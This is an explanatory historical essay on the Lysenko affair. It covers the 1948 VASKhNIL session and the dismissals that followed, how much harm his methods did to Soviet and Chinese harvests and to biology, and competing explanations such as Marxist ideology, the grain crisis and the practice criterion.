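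Stalin, who had promised Lysenko support in autumn 1947, approved a session of VASKhNIL, the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences. The academy normally elected its own members, but on 15 July 1948 the government appointed 35 new academicians by decree. On 23 July Georgii Malenkov, one of Stalin's closest associates, sent Stalin a draft of Lysenko's speech, and Stalin edited it himself. Medvedev writes that Lysenko and Malenkov came to Stalin's office on the evening of 27 July to get his approval. The session opened four days later.

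About 700 people attended the meeting, which a deputy minister chaired in the Ministry of Agriculture building. Besides biologists and agronomists, the audience included livestock specialists, economists and farm machinery operators. According to the official record, VASKhNIL's *О положении в биологической науке* (1948), 47 academicians took part. If all 35 newcomers were there, about three in four of them had their seats because of the decree.

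Lysenko's speech took up the whole of 31 July. Besides making the claims about heredity described earlier, he complained that university departments taught Mendelism-Morganism and pushed Michurinism aside, and he attacked several of his recent critics by name. His main target was Ivan Schmalhausen, the country's leading evolutionary theorist. The discussion began after the next day's visit to Lysenko's wheat plots.

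Of the 56 speakers, 8 defended genetics. They were cautious and did not question the achievements that Lysenko's school claimed in farming. They asked for genetics to continue alongside Michurinism and for different schools to be free to argue. The geneticists Sos Alikhanian and Anton Zhebrak said that a ban would damage agriculture. The physiologist Boris Zavadovskii answered the charge that genetics was useless in practice by pointing out that farms had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye varieties bred by geneticists. Petr Zhukovskii, the botanist who had suspected stray pollen in Lysenko's tomatoes, invited him to write a textbook and promised to accept his method if it worked.

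Two of the eight challenged Lysenko's theory. Schmalhausen explained how mutation and natural selection together produce adaptations, and showed how little biology Prezent and his associates knew. Iosif Rapoport, who used chemicals to cause mutations, argued that the method would speed up breeding by giving breeders more variants to choose from. He also reminded the session that it was Lamarckism that conflicted with Darwin's theory of selection. He said biologists were close to understanding what genes are, less than five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

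Nearly all the other speakers praised Lysenko, including 15 of the 35 new academicians. They called the geneticists "fly breeders" and their science hostile to the people, and many complained that geneticists had oppressed them. Some defenders of genetics still hoped that the party would leave the question to scientists, which was reasonable because the leadership had stopped short of settling the debates of 1936 and 1939. But *Pravda* printed Lysenko's speech on 4 August, in the middle of the session, which was a strong hint that the leadership would settle the dispute this time.

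In his closing statement, Lysenko confirmed that the party's Central Committee "has examined my report and approved it." From then on, anyone who disagreed with him about heredity was also disagreeing with the party. Three of the eight defenders recanted at once. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, all the others except Rapoport did so later.

Zhebrak explained his reasons in a letter to *Pravda*. He wrote that he had defended his views for as long as the party recognized both schools of genetics, but that as a party member he could not maintain a position the Central Committee considered wrong. He did not say that any evidence had changed his mind. Rapoport refused to admit any mistake. The party expelled him, which people considered a worse punishment than losing a job, and it took him ten years to return to science.

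### The order of 23 August

On 9 August the party's Secretariat, which handled appointments, began to replace the heads of the main colleges of agriculture and biology. Vasilii Nemchinov, who had defended his staff at the session, lost the directorship of the Timiriazev Agricultural Academy in Moscow to one of Lysenko's supporters. Lysenko took over the academy's department of genetics and breeding. Prezent became dean of biology at Moscow State University and head of the department of Darwinism at Leningrad State University.

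On 23 August the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, ordered universities and colleges to dismiss everyone who had actively fought against the Michurinists and had failed to educate students in their doctrine. The second part mattered most for ordinary lecturers, because someone who had never spoken against Lysenko could still be guilty of having taught the standard course. Kaftanov also told the heads of these institutions to reorganize teaching and research around Michurinism and to "vigorously root out" genetics.

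Officials withdrew and destroyed several biology textbooks, including Schmalhausen's on Darwinism. They also had stocks of mutant organisms destroyed, which did more lasting damage to research. Geneticists locate genes by crossing flies that carry known mutations, and laboratories must keep each mutant line alive. Unlike a book, which a library can replace with another copy, a line kept in only one laboratory is lost when its flies die.

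Moscow State University dismissed dozens of leading biologists, including the whole staff of its departments of genetics and Darwinism. In Tomsk more than 50 people lost their posts. Sergei Chetverikov, a founder of population genetics whom the police had already arrested and deported once, resigned as head of his department at Gorky. He said no geneticist would believe him if he claimed to have given up genetics. Konstantin Murashinskii, a fungus specialist in Omsk, rejected the session's decisions, faced a charge of fascist sympathies and killed himself. Dmitrii Sabinin, a plant physiologist who had signed a newspaper reply to Lysenko in 1947, also killed himself.

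### How many people lost their posts?

Popular histories often say that the Soviet state dismissed, imprisoned or killed about 3,000 biologists because of Lysenko. The figure probably goes back to an estimate by Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an Academy of Sciences commission on the history of Soviet genetics. He wrote that 127 teachers, including 66 professors, lost their jobs in the autumn of 1948 alone, and that "several thousands of people" lost their jobs, were demoted or had to give up leading positions after the session.

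Unlike the popular figure, Strunnikov's estimate gives no exact total, starts in August 1948, and covers only what happened to people's jobs. It leaves out the prisoners and the dead of 1936–43, for whom there are only partial lists, such as the one for Vavilov's institute. It also extends well beyond genetics. By one estimate, about 300 geneticists suffered administrative persecution after the session, so most of the thousands in Strunnikov's estimate must have worked in other fields or simply failed to support Lysenko in their posts.

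The most reliable figure for 1948 is the 127 teachers who were dismissed. If "several thousands" means three thousand, the 127 were about 4% of the total, and the rest would include people whom Strunnikov counted because they were demoted. More than half of the 127 were professors, and dismissing them was an efficient way to suppress a science because they set the courses and chose the research students.

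### How biologists coped

Some breeders kept their methods and changed only how they described them. Pavel Lukianenko, a student of Vavilov's, had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. At the session he said that he had based the work on Michurinism, although his own account made clear that he relied on Vavilov's approach. Eichfeld also understood the value of genetics in breeding, but told the session that he used Lysenko's methods.

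This pretence was easier for a breeder than for a fruit-fly geneticist. Crossing was Michurin's own method, so a breeder who crossed two wheats and selected the best offspring could truthfully claim to follow him. No inspector could tell from the wheat which theory had guided the breeder. The pretence let breeders keep producing useful varieties, but it also let Lysenko's supporters claim every good wheat as proof of his doctrine. Anyone who applied the practice criterion to Lukianenko's wheat would have credited the wrong theory.

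Other biologists looked for work in different fields or stayed unemployed for a long time. Memories of the purge made open resistance harder. The protozoologist Iurii Polianskii, a war veteran who lost his post at Leningrad State University, said in 1987 that he had feared breaking under torture and incriminating his friends, but had not been afraid for himself. His fear was realistic. In July 1944 NKVD officers threatened to arrest Ferri's wife and daughter until he agreed to work for them, and he killed himself the next day.

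As president of the Academy of Sciences, Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother, had to decide how the whole institution would respond to the VASKhNIL session. His election in 1945 had followed the rules on paper, but *Выборы или выбор*, a Russian study of it, describes two weeks of preparation in the Kremlin beforehand to settle who would win. When the Academy's presidium met on 24–26 August 1948, the physiologist Leon Orbeli, who headed the biology division, refused to repent. The presidium replaced him with Aleksandr Oparin, a supporter of Lysenko known for his theory of the origin of life. Vavilov declared Lysenko's ideas correct and promised to eliminate "reactionary-idealistic biology" from the Academy's institutes and journals. In his diary he wrote, "Everything is so sad and shameful."

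In return, the leadership let the Academy remove its anti-Michurinists itself, and Borinskaya and colleagues credit this compromise with keeping its losses below those of the universities. It probably did save some jobs, but the Academy also had fewer geneticists left to dismiss, because Lysenko had run its Institute of Genetics since 1940 and most of the geneticists who survived the first phase worked in universities. The compromise did not protect other biologists for long, because in 1950 the Academy itself held sessions that condemned leading work in physiology, cytology and microbiology.

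## How much harm did his methods do to harvests and to science?

Lysenko's methods used up labour and seed on Soviet farms and produced little or no extra grain. They did not cause the Soviet famines, and they were probably a minor cause of the Chinese famine of 1959–61. They did more harm to biology, and that damage lasted longer.

Both kinds of harm are hard to measure. The government that ordered farms to use his methods also controlled the harvest figures, and nobody can count the discoveries that Soviet geneticists would have made if the state had left them alone.

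### Vernalization on the farms

Vernalization appealed to officials partly because cold winters with little snow had killed much of the wheat sown in autumn, a risk that spring sowing avoided. *Making Sense of the Lysenko Affair* (Flores, 2021) puts the Ukrainian losses of the late 1920s at five million hectares in one year and seven million in the next.

Farms could also treat spring wheat, which needs less cold. The biostatistician Lev Zhivotovsky (2014), in *Неизвестный Лысенко* ("The Unknown Lysenko"), gives treatment times of one to two weeks at 5–10 °C for spring wheat and four to seven weeks at lower temperatures for winter wheat. Treated plants developed faster, and in a dry region a few days could matter, because a crop that fills its grain before the summer drought escapes some of the damage. Ripening early gained nothing in a wet summer, so any benefit would have varied with the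 place and the year.

Zhivotovsky wrote his book to defend Lysenko, and Borinskaya and colleagues accuse him of ignoring facts and distorting quotations. This makes it more believable when he concedes that vernalization failed on a mass scale. If the shed was slightly too warm or the grain slightly too wet, the seed overheated, or it grew long sprouts that snapped off in the sowing machines. Each variety needed its own temperature and duration, which also differed by region, and the country did not have enough trained people to work them out locally.

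Zhivotovsky argues that the farms applied a sound method badly. But the farms were known in 1931 to lack skilled staff, and a method that works only when experts apply it is a poor one to order for a whole country. Zhivotovsky also quotes the plant scientist R. O. Whyte, who admired Lysenko's early work but thought in 1948 that farms were unlikely to adopt vernalization widely. Whyte's possible exception was regions of countries such as the Soviet Union or India where drought or rain made a few days' difference in ripening important.

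Treating the seed took considerable labour. At 100 kilograms per hectare, a farm sowing 500 hectares had to treat 50 tonnes of grain. That much wheat covers about 670 square metres of floor, more than two tennis courts, when spread ten centimetres deep.

Because fewer treated seeds germinated, farms needed to sow more grain. Suppose the treatment killed one seed in ten, an invented figure. To get as many plants as before, a farm would need 111 kilograms of seed per hectare instead of 100. With harvests of 700 to 800 kilograms per hectare, the extra 11 kilograms would be about 1.5% of the crop. The treatment would have had to raise yields by that much just to replace the extra seed, without counting the labour.

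The area of vernalized crops grew quickly after 1931, but the government had ordered the method, so the growth shows only that farms obeyed. Many farms later stopped using it, which limited the damage. Flores writes that in the 1940s, while newspapers went on praising Lysenko, local officials increasingly left vernalization out of their plans and went back to methods that worked.

### Farm questionnaires and field trials

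Lysenko claimed that vernalization raised wheat yields by as much as 15%. Memorial University's web page *TD Lysenko (1898–1976)* reports that the data showed only marginal gains. Borinskaya and colleagues are harsher, writing that standard tests did not confirm the effects he claimed for his techniques. Both accounts could be true if treated wheat did slightly better in some dry places and no better elsewhere.

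A Medley of Potpourri (2019), a blog and so a weak source, says his 15% figure came solely from questionnaires that farmers filled in. If so, he could easily have found a gain that did not exist.

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 farms each sow one field with treated wheat and another with untreated wheat, and that the treatment has no effect. The two fields still differ in soil, moisture and care. The treated field yields 30% more on 250 farms, the same on 500 and 30% less on 250, so the average difference is zero. Now suppose that 60% of the farms with a gain return the questionnaire, 20% of those with no difference and 8% of those with a loss. That makes 150 replies with a gain, 100 with no difference and 20 with a loss, for an average gain of about 14%.

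Sending out more questionnaires would not correct the error. With 10,000 farms and the same reply rates, the average would still be about 14%, but it would look more trustworthy because 2,700 farms had replied. A trial at an experimental station avoids the error because the agronomist sows treated and untreated strips side by side, repeats them across the field and records every strip, including those with poor yields.

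Soviet farms had strong reasons not to report poor results. Lysenko blamed his failures on enemies, so a farm chairman who reported that treated wheat had done worse might seem to be confessing to sabotage. A chairman could also please district officials by planting the treated seed on the best land, which would bias the results even if every farm replied.

Lysenko's own experiments were no more careful. In 1937 he announced that he had turned a winter wheat called Kooperatorka into a spring wheat. According to Flores, the experiment had two samples, and one died. Critics told him he needed controls and genetically pure plants. With only one surviving sample, he could not rule out a stray grain or an accidental cross, but he declared success and moved on to another subject.

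### Potatoes, trees, maize and cows

Some of Lysenko's other advice was better. In the hot south of the Soviet Union, potatoes gave smaller crops each time farmers replanted their own tubers, mainly because of viruses that insects spread between plants and that infected tubers carried into the next crop. Lysenko told farms to plant in summer, so that the new tubers would form in the cool of autumn. Zhivotovsky overstates the benefit when he credits this with ridding seed potatoes of viruses, because an infected tuber stays infected in any season. Late planting may have let healthy plants avoid some of the insects, but the crop had to start in hot, dry soil and had fewer weeks to grow.

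During the food shortages of the 1940s, Lysenko also recommended planting only the eyes of potatoes, the buds from which new shoots grow, so that people could eat the rest. Planting a hectare normally takes two tonnes or more of seed potatoes, so this saved a lot of food. Zhivotovsky claims that it saved millions of lives but gives no calculation. He also describes the method as long forgotten, so Lysenko revived it.

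The shelterbelts were a bigger undertaking. These strips of trees, meant to protect fields from wind and hold snow on them, were part of a plan to transform the steppe that Stalin launched in 1948. Raising, planting, watering and weeding seedlings over such an area would have taken more workers than the country could spare. Lysenko proposed sowing several acorns in each hole, leaving wide gaps between the rows for machines to weed, and otherwise leaving the trees untended. He expected the young oaks in a cluster to help one another compete with the grass.

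This expectation was partly reasonable, because seedlings growing close together can shade out grass that would smother a single seedling. Zhivotovsky says that most clusters produced at least one tree, but that many trees died later, when they ran out of space and began to compete. Lysenko had told the 1948 session that members of a species do not compete, so even his defender's account contradicts the theory behind the planting.

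Flores, by contrast, calls the planting a great failure that the newspapers reported as a success, and says that Lysenko soon lost responsibility for it. The plan ended after Stalin died in 1953. To choose between the two accounts, we would need to compare how many trees survived per thousand acorns sown in clusters and per thousand sown singly on similar land. Neither author gives these figures. Failure seems more likely, because other Soviet scientists openly criticized cluster planting while Lysenko was still powerful.

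Lysenko's resistance to hybrid maize probably did more harm than either. To make hybrid seed, a breeder pollinates maize plants with their own pollen for several generations, which produces uniform but weak lines, and then crosses two of these lines to get very vigorous offspring. The method makes sense only if the weak lines carry different harmful genes, whose effects the cross masks. Lysenko objected to inbreeding, and his doctrine rejected genes. American farmers switched almost entirely to hybrid maize between the early 1930s and the 1950s. The Soviet Union began to grow it on a large scale only in the mid-1950s, after Khrushchev bought hybrid seed from an Iowa farmer, Roswell Garst.

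American maize yields rose greatly over those years, but fertilizer explains part of the rise, so Soviet farms would not have gained as much from the seed alone. Maize was also a fairly small crop in the Soviet Union until Khrushchev promoted it. Lysenko may have been right about that campaign. By Zhivotovsky's account, he opposed planting maize across regions with unsuitable soil and climate, and also opposed ploughing up the dry eastern grasslands.

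In the 1950s Lysenko turned to cattle. At his farm near Moscow, which inspectors examined in 1965, he crossed bulls of the Jersey breed, which is small and gives very rich milk, with larger cows. Collective farms received crossbred bulls in the hope that their daughters would give richer milk. Suppose that Jersey milk contains 5.5% fat and ordinary milk 3.7%. A crossbred bull has half its genes from the Jersey side, so its daughters by ordinary cows have a quarter on average. If each gene adds a little, their milk would contain about 4.15% fat, a quarter of the way to the Jersey figure. Their own daughters would lose half of that gain. Farms that replaced purebred bulls with these crosses also weakened their herds for later breeding, and this took years to repair because cattle breed slowly.

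Lysenko did not run his own herd as a breeder would. Zhivotovsky repeats the recollections of people who knew him, who said he refused to send retired bulls and record-breaking cows to slaughter because he thought they deserved a monument. He kept them on the farm's books until they died, they recalled.

### Did he cause the Soviet famines?

Lysenko cannot have been a main cause of the famine of 1932–33, because collectivization and grain seizures had already brought hunger by 1931, when the government ordered farms to adopt vernalization. Crop disease and bad weather made the hunger worse. In the Kuban, a grain region in the south, rust badly damaged the wheat. The leadership turned to Lysenko because agriculture was already failing.

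The scale does not fit either. Even if vernalization had cut yields by a fifth on every treated field, far worse than any of the evidence suggests, farms would have had to treat the seed for half of the country's grain land to cut the national harvest by a tenth. They would have had to do this within two seasons of the order, in sheds that most of them did not have.

The famine after the Second World War also had other causes. Soviet farming had lost workers, animals and machines in the war, drought struck in 1946, and the state went on collecting grain. By then many districts were abandoning vernalization, and Lysenko had only just received Stalin's branching wheat.

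A more plausible charge is that he kept harvests low in ordinary years, but national statistics cannot show whether he did. Grain yields were higher in 1933–35 than in 1931–32, while the vernalized area was growing, but farms were recovering from a disaster. The official figures were also unreliable. In 1939, for example, the government redefined average yield to include grain that was lost before anyone could use it.

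Farms had other problems large enough to explain the poor yields. Because the state set compulsory deliveries according to the area sown, collective farms had a reason to sow grain on as much land as possible and neglect crop rotation, so weeds spread. Much of the good seed disappeared after the poor harvest of 1936, and peasants who earned little from the collective farm tried to leave it. Research under a better president of VASKhNIL could not have fixed these problems. But Lysenko made it easier for the leadership to believe it could raise yields without changing how it treated the peasants.

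### China's close planting

The charge is stronger for China, where officials adopted one of Lysenko's ideas just before a famine. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize and to farm in huge communes. Officials told farmers to plough deeply and to plant crops much closer together. The close planting drew on Lysenko's claim that plants of the same species do not compete. The famine that followed killed at least 15 million people, and perhaps 40 million.

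By then, Lysenko's doctrine no longer had official protection in China. Borinskaya and colleagues note that the state had rehabilitated genetics in 1956, though geneticists soon suffered persecution again along with other scientists. So officials enforced close planting as part of the party's campaign and did not need a Lysenkoist monopoly in biology to do it.

Close planting reduces the food supply in two ways. Past a certain density, competition cuts the yield, and thin stems fall over. The extra seed is also grain that people could have eaten. In an invented example, a field sown with 100 kilograms of seed yields 1,500, which leaves 1,400. If the farm instead sows 500 kilograms and harvests 1,200, it has 700 left. If a tenth of the land were planted this way, the total supply would fall by 5%, which is a serious loss in a poor country but much smaller than the one that occurred.

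According to official figures that China released later, the grain harvest fell from 195 million tonnes in 1957 to 170 million in 1959 and about 143 million in 1960. The state also increased its grain collection from about 48 million tonnes in 1957 to 67 million in 1959. This left the villages with about 147 million tonnes in 1957 and 103 million in 1959, before the state sold some grain back. Of that drop of 44 million tonnes, 25 million came from the smaller harvest and 19 million from heavier collection.

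In *The Great Leap Forward*, Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang (2005) estimate that about a third of the collapse in output came from moving labour and other resources from farming to industry. They attribute more than a quarter to excessive procurement, which left peasants too hungry to work properly. If they are right, the weather and all other causes, including close planting, together account for roughly two fifths.

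Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961* that death rates during the famine were higher where farms grew more food per person, which was not the case in normal years. They argue that this happened because the state set quotas based on the harvest it expected, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when the harvest fell short.

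In an invented example, one village expects to harvest 400 kilograms of grain per person and must deliver 180, while another expects 250 and must deliver 30. Both plan to keep 220. If both harvests come in a fifth lower and the quotas stay the same, the first village keeps 140 kilograms per person and the second keeps 170, so the village that grew more has less to eat.

Close planting would produce the same pattern only if the productive regions had also adopted it most fully. That is possible, since enthusiasm for it varied from place to place, but close planting would not explain why the state collected more grain from a smaller harvest.

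False reporting explains much of that. In 1958 local officials competed to announce record harvests, and the government at first claimed 375 million tonnes for the year, a figure it later cut to 200 million. Some of the most famous fields were staged, with ripe rice from several plots packed into one. Close planting mattered here too, because people who thought crowded plants help one another would more easily believe such a field was real. Making these claims more believable may have been the larger part of Lysenko's contribution to the famine. But officials also exaggerated steel production, which had nothing to do with his theories, so they would probably have inflated the grain figures without him.

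### What biology lost

Popular accounts often say that Lysenko set Soviet genetics back by thirty years. That is roughly how long he had influence, from his rise in the mid-1930s to his fall in 1965, but the field could have fallen behind by more or less than that. Estimating the delay would require comparing something countable, such as publications, trained students or the dates when laboratories adopted new techniques.

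The interruption in teaching is one measure of the harm to science. Kaftanov's order of August 1948 removed genetics from the universities. Mikhail Navashin began to lecture on it again in Leningrad in 1955, and in 1963 Mikhail Lobashev published the first genetics textbook since the ban. Three successive classes of students could have completed a five-year degree in the fifteen years without a textbook. Elsewhere, genetics generally returned to educational programmes only after Khrushchev fell in 1964.

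Research restarted earlier in a few places. In 1956–57 physics institutes of the Academy of Sciences set up genetics laboratories, and the Academy founded an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, in Siberia. The complete institutional break therefore lasted closer to eight years than thirty. But the new laboratories needed people who knew the methods of genetics, and the universities had stopped training them.

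The timing was especially bad for molecular biology. In 1927 the Moscow biologist Nikolai Koltsov had proposed that a chromosome is a giant molecule that serves as a template for its own copies. He was wrong that the molecule was a protein but right about copying from a template. Rapoport was still out of science when Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA and biologists elsewhere began to work out how genes function. Nobody can know whether Soviet scientists would have made any particular discovery, but some of the people best prepared to do so had died in prison or lost their laboratories.

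Bad research replaced some of the science that was lost. At the Academy's 1950 sessions, speakers praised Olga Lepeshinskaia, who claimed to have watched cells form out of structureless living matter, and Gevork Boshian, who claimed that viruses turn into bacteria, and bacteria into viruses and antibiotics. A doctor who believed Boshian would have misunderstood how infections start.

Plant breeding suffered less than genetics. Vavilov's former institute resumed collecting after the war, sent out 130 expeditions between 1946 and 1965, and gathered about 200,000 new samples. Lukianenko, working far from Moscow in Krasnodar, used wheats from Vavilov's collection to breed Bezostaya-1. It resisted rust and had short, strong straw that could carry a heavy ear without falling over. The American breeder Norman Borlaug pursued the same combination in Mexico, and his wheats later raised harvests across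 much of Asia.

Bezostaya-1 shows that an able Soviet breeder could keep up with the best in the world under Lysenko, but not how many others could have done so. Its breeder, Lukianenko, had avoided an open quarrel with Lysenko. Karpechenko, who in the 1920s had made a fertile hybrid between a radish and a cabbage by doubling its chromosomes, quarrelled openly with Lysenko and was shot by the NKVD.

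The estimates of personal losses vary in quality. Strunnikov's figure of 127 dismissed teachers is a count, and the list for Vavilov's institute consists of identifiable people. In *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), the historian David Joravsky traced the careers of a large group of Soviet biologists and agricultural scientists. He found that the police had arrested a fairly small percentage of them. Most of Lysenko's opponents stayed free, though a considerable number lost their jobs. Many found work in the same field or a neighbouring one, and some kept publishing ordinary genetics, disguised with a few Lysenkoist paragraphs. Joravsky's findings fit the breeders' record better than the claim that Lysenko destroyed Soviet biology. But the percentage gives every scientist equal weight, and the police had killed several of the leaders.

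The 1948 session also harmed biology abroad, as almost all socialist countries began to require the teaching of Michurinism. It took hold unevenly, according to Borinskaya and colleagues. East German biologists largely ignored it, and Hungary began to undo it in 1953. Articles promoting it disappeared in Poland after 1956, but it survived in Romania until the mid-1960s. A historian could estimate the scientific lag better by comparing how quickly each country's biologists caught up than by subtracting one date from another.

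In the Soviet Union, the men who had risen with Lysenko kept many of their posts after 1964. They ran VASKhNIL and headed departments in agricultural colleges, where they went on training students. Pavel Lobanov, the deputy minister who had chaired the 1948 session, was president of VASKhNIL from 1965 to 1978.

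## Was Marxist ideology the cause?

Marxism helped cause Lysenkoism, but more by shaping Soviet officials' views of science than their views of heredity. Historians have also blamed the farm crisis, rivalry between groups of scientists and Stalin's personal convictions. These explanations overlap, and each accounts for some events better than others.

A few facts are hard to reconcile with almost all of these explanations. Ukrainian officials promoted Lysenko in 1929, before he had a theory of heredity. The party left genetics legal until 1948. In 1950 it settled a dispute in linguistics in favour of the traditional scholars over the revolutionary ones. Lysenko kept his influence for more than ten years after Stalin died.

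### The "new Soviet man"

The best-known explanation is that communists wanted acquired characteristics to be heritable because they hoped to remake human beings. Pappas (2024), in *Lysenko, Mbeki, and RFK Jr*, writes that the theory fitted perfectly with the official ideal of a "new Soviet man", whose improvements would pass to later generations. Socialism would give people better food, schooling and work, and if children inherited what their parents had gained, each generation would start ahead of the last instead of having to learn everything afresh, as genetics implied.

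But if good conditions improve heredity, centuries of poverty must have damaged the heredity of workers and peasants, and the old aristocracy must have the best heredity in the country. Marxists therefore had as much reason to reject the idea as to welcome it.

Joravsky, who traced the careers of Soviet biologists, found no link between Lamarckism and what Soviet communists thought about people and society. Lysenko's campaign was about wheat, potatoes and cows. *Getting Started on Lysenkoism* (Young, 1978) accepts Joravsky's finding that the doctrine did not come from Lamarckian ideas, though it was compatible with them. Young was a Marxist who disliked much else in Joravsky's book, so his agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible. He adds that the American historian Loren Graham had reached similar conclusions.

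Dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy, did not clearly favour Lysenko either. It held that everything is matter and that slow changes build up to sudden leaps. This fitted Lysenko's claim that his wheat changed species "by a leap", but it also fitted genetics, since genes are matter and mutations are sudden changes. Before he worked with Lysenko, Prezent had used the same philosophy to defend genetics.

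Socialists abroad were divided too. In 1948 and 1949 two socialists, Hermann Muller and the playwright George Bernard Shaw, argued about Lysenko in an American literary magazine. Muller had moved to the Soviet Union in 1933 hoping to help build the new society. Shaw believed in the inheritance of acquired characteristics. According to Roll-Hansen (2013), Shaw won over most of the readers, who found Muller condescending.

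Lamarckism was also fairly common outside the Soviet Union. Western journals were still publishing experiments in its favour in the 1920s and 1930s, and Young points out that a standard history of biology from 1928 described natural selection as discredited. In 1930, a Soviet official who believed in the inheritance of acquired characteristics was behind the research, but so were many educated people who had never read Marx.

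Marxists did have an ideological reason to dislike genetics, and it had little to do with Lamarck. Eugenicists used the science of heredity to rank people and races, and the Nazis made eugenics state policy. Medvedev writes that Stalin, like many people at the time, associated genes with racial doctrines he found unacceptable. This helps to explain why it was shrewd of Lysenko to attack eugenics in his letter of October 1947. It doesn't explain why officials took up vernalization in 1929, because nobody was then presenting it as an argument against racism.

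Lysenko's doctrine once served communism, but it has since attracted Russian nationalists too. *Lawyers, Guns & Money's Lysenkoism (2026)*, a post on an American blog, reproduces a scholarly account of his revival in Russia. His former doctoral student Petr Kononkov has presented him as a patriot with a worldview rooted in Russian Orthodox culture. One of Kononkov's books, which received funding from a federal government agency, portrays Lysenko's opponents as traitors to the nation. These writers admire Stalin, but they defend Lysenko mainly as a Russian against the West.

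### Grain and distrust

Joravsky put more weight on farm policy and on the power of party bosses. The biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins, in a 1976 essay that Young summarizes, thought this explanation left out too much. They looked at the social conditions that had made officials want a man like Lysenko, rather than blaming Stalin or one ambitious agronomist. Both were Marxists who worked on evolutionary genetics, which is evidence that Marxism and genetics can be compatible.

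One of these was the shortage of grain for sale. In a 1928 speech, Stalin said the harvest had recovered to its level before the First World War, but only half as much grain was reaching the market. By Young's figures, small peasant farms grew over 80% of the country's grain and ate at least 85% of what they grew. If they grew exactly 80% and sold 15% of it, they supplied the market with 12% of the national harvest. The towns needed more than that, and so did the government, which wanted to export grain to pay for heavy industry.

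Collectivization was one way to get the grain, and a quick rise in yields would have been another. Young writes that by then "miracles were needed in agriculture." He connects this with an argument among Soviet economists about planning. One group, known as the "geneticists" though their work had nothing to do with genes, held that a plan had to stay within the limits of the existing economy. Their opponents thought a plan could remove those limits, and Stalin sided with them. Young sees the same attitude in the debates over planning and biology, and the parallel seems plausible. An official who had just heard an economist say that industry could not grow as fast as planned might well have had little patience with a breeder who needed twelve years.

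Soyfer links the farm crisis more directly to the attack on genetics. He writes that Lysenko realized he could claim to meet the party's breeding deadline by rejecting genetics as a science. The geneticists' long timetable followed from their theory, so if the theory was false, the delay was unnecessary.

The other condition was distrust of experts. Lewontin and Levins note that most senior scientists of 1930 came from the educated middle classes of tsarist Russia, and that many had opposed the Bolsheviks. The state kept them on because it had nobody else. Lysenko, a peasant's son who had trained after the revolution, looked safer. *Why dogma into science won't go* (Times Higher Education, 2005), a review of a book by the historian Nils Roll-Hansen, lists his origins and his apparent union of theory and practice among the things that counted in his favour.

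This account explains 1929–31 well. It also helps with the years after 1953, since Khrushchev too was desperate for better harvests. *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again* (Pollock, 2009) shows that party officials criticized Lysenko harshly in Stalin's last years, while official ideology was moving towards respect for scientific truth. Under Khrushchev, that shift went further in nearly every field except agriculture, where Lysenko kept his power. Pollock attributes this partly to Khrushchev's attempt to restore party-mindedness, the principle that the party's outlook comes first, so ideology still mattered.

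The farm crisis explains the 1948 ban less well. By then Lysenko had missed nearly every deadline he had set himself, and breeders who used genetics had their wheat and rye growing on millions of hectares. A government that only wanted food would have had good reason to keep both Lysenko's camp and these breeders at work.

### The practice criterion

Roll-Hansen wanted to know why the leadership did not get better advice. He had written about the practice criterion, the principle that practical usefulness proves a theory, since at least 1989, when he published *The Practice Criterion and the Rise of Lysenkoism*. The principle seems as if it should have discredited Lysenko, because his methods did not work.

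Roll-Hansen answers that the Soviet version of the test measured success over a short period and left the judgment to politicians. Both features helped Lysenko. Yields vary from year to year with the weather, so suppose that a useless method has an even chance of beating the ordinary one in any single season. Half of all useless methods will then pass a one-season test, but only one in 32 will pass a test that requires winning five seasons in a row. An official with a two-year deadline cannot wait for the longer test, and will adopt many methods that do nothing.

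The officials who judged the results had also ordered the method. A commissar who had told farms to vernalize millions of hectares could not easily report a year later that the order was a mistake. Until the results came in, officials could judge only promises, so the criterion favored the scientist who promised most, as it had in the breeding contest of the early 1930s.

Over twenty years this changed the scientists too. In *A lesson from Lysenkoism?*, an essay for the German climate scientist Hans von Storch's blog, Roll-Hansen (2010) suggests that Soviet Marxism blurred the difference between facts and values, which encouraged wishful thinking among scientists as well as politicians. The state was also building research institutes too fast to keep to the usual hiring standards. He thinks that by 1948 the whole system had lost much of its ability to give independent advice.

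Vavilov is Roll-Hansen's main example. As late as the summer of 1935, Vavilov was vigorously defending Lysenko in scientific debates, and that year he gave Lysenko's ideas a prominent place in a treatise on plant breeding. But according to Roll-Hansen, Vavilov admired Lysenko's physiology and had doubted his genetics from the start. He hesitated to voice these doubts in public because he expected that proper experiments would eventually persuade even the politicians. The terror of 1936–37 ended that hope. Waiting for the experiments would have been sensible in a country where a president of VASKhNIL could attack a bad theory without risk, but in the Soviet Union it left Lysenko without his most respected critic for several years.

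A reader commenting on the 2010 essay objected that the Soviet Union was a closed and terrorized society, and that Lysenko sold his science to the party elite, who forced it on his colleagues. The objection is serious because governments everywhere press agricultural scientists for useful results. American farm research in the same years had to justify its budget, yet the United States had no equivalent of Lysenko. Roll-Hansen partly concedes the point, saying that the suppression of public criticism made mistakes hard to correct. Jon Turney, reviewing Roll-Hansen's book, also thought that planning science turns into policing it only in rather special conditions.

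The practice criterion also helped some sciences. Physicists could point to nuclear technology, and that protected them. The criterion therefore cannot be the whole cause, but it explains why so many competent people gave Lysenko the benefit of the doubt for so long, which the other accounts do not. It is also the clearest way in which Marxism mattered, because official Marxist teaching held that political success could confirm a scientific theory, whereas Lysenko's doctrine of heredity owed little to Marx.

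### Scientists who appealed to Stalin

Kojevnikov (1998), in *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work*, objects that most explanations generalize from biology alone. The party listed five great successes in the sciences between 1947 and 1951, and the others look very different from biology. In linguistics, Nikolai Marr's followers had a revolutionary, anti-Western "new doctrine on language" much like Lysenko's in spirit. But the party silenced them in June 1950, and the winner was an ordinary comparative method that foreign linguists also used. In physiology, Ivan Pavlov's pupils argued over which of them was most faithful to their dead teacher and should run his institutes. The economists' meeting of 1951 apparently ended without any resolution.

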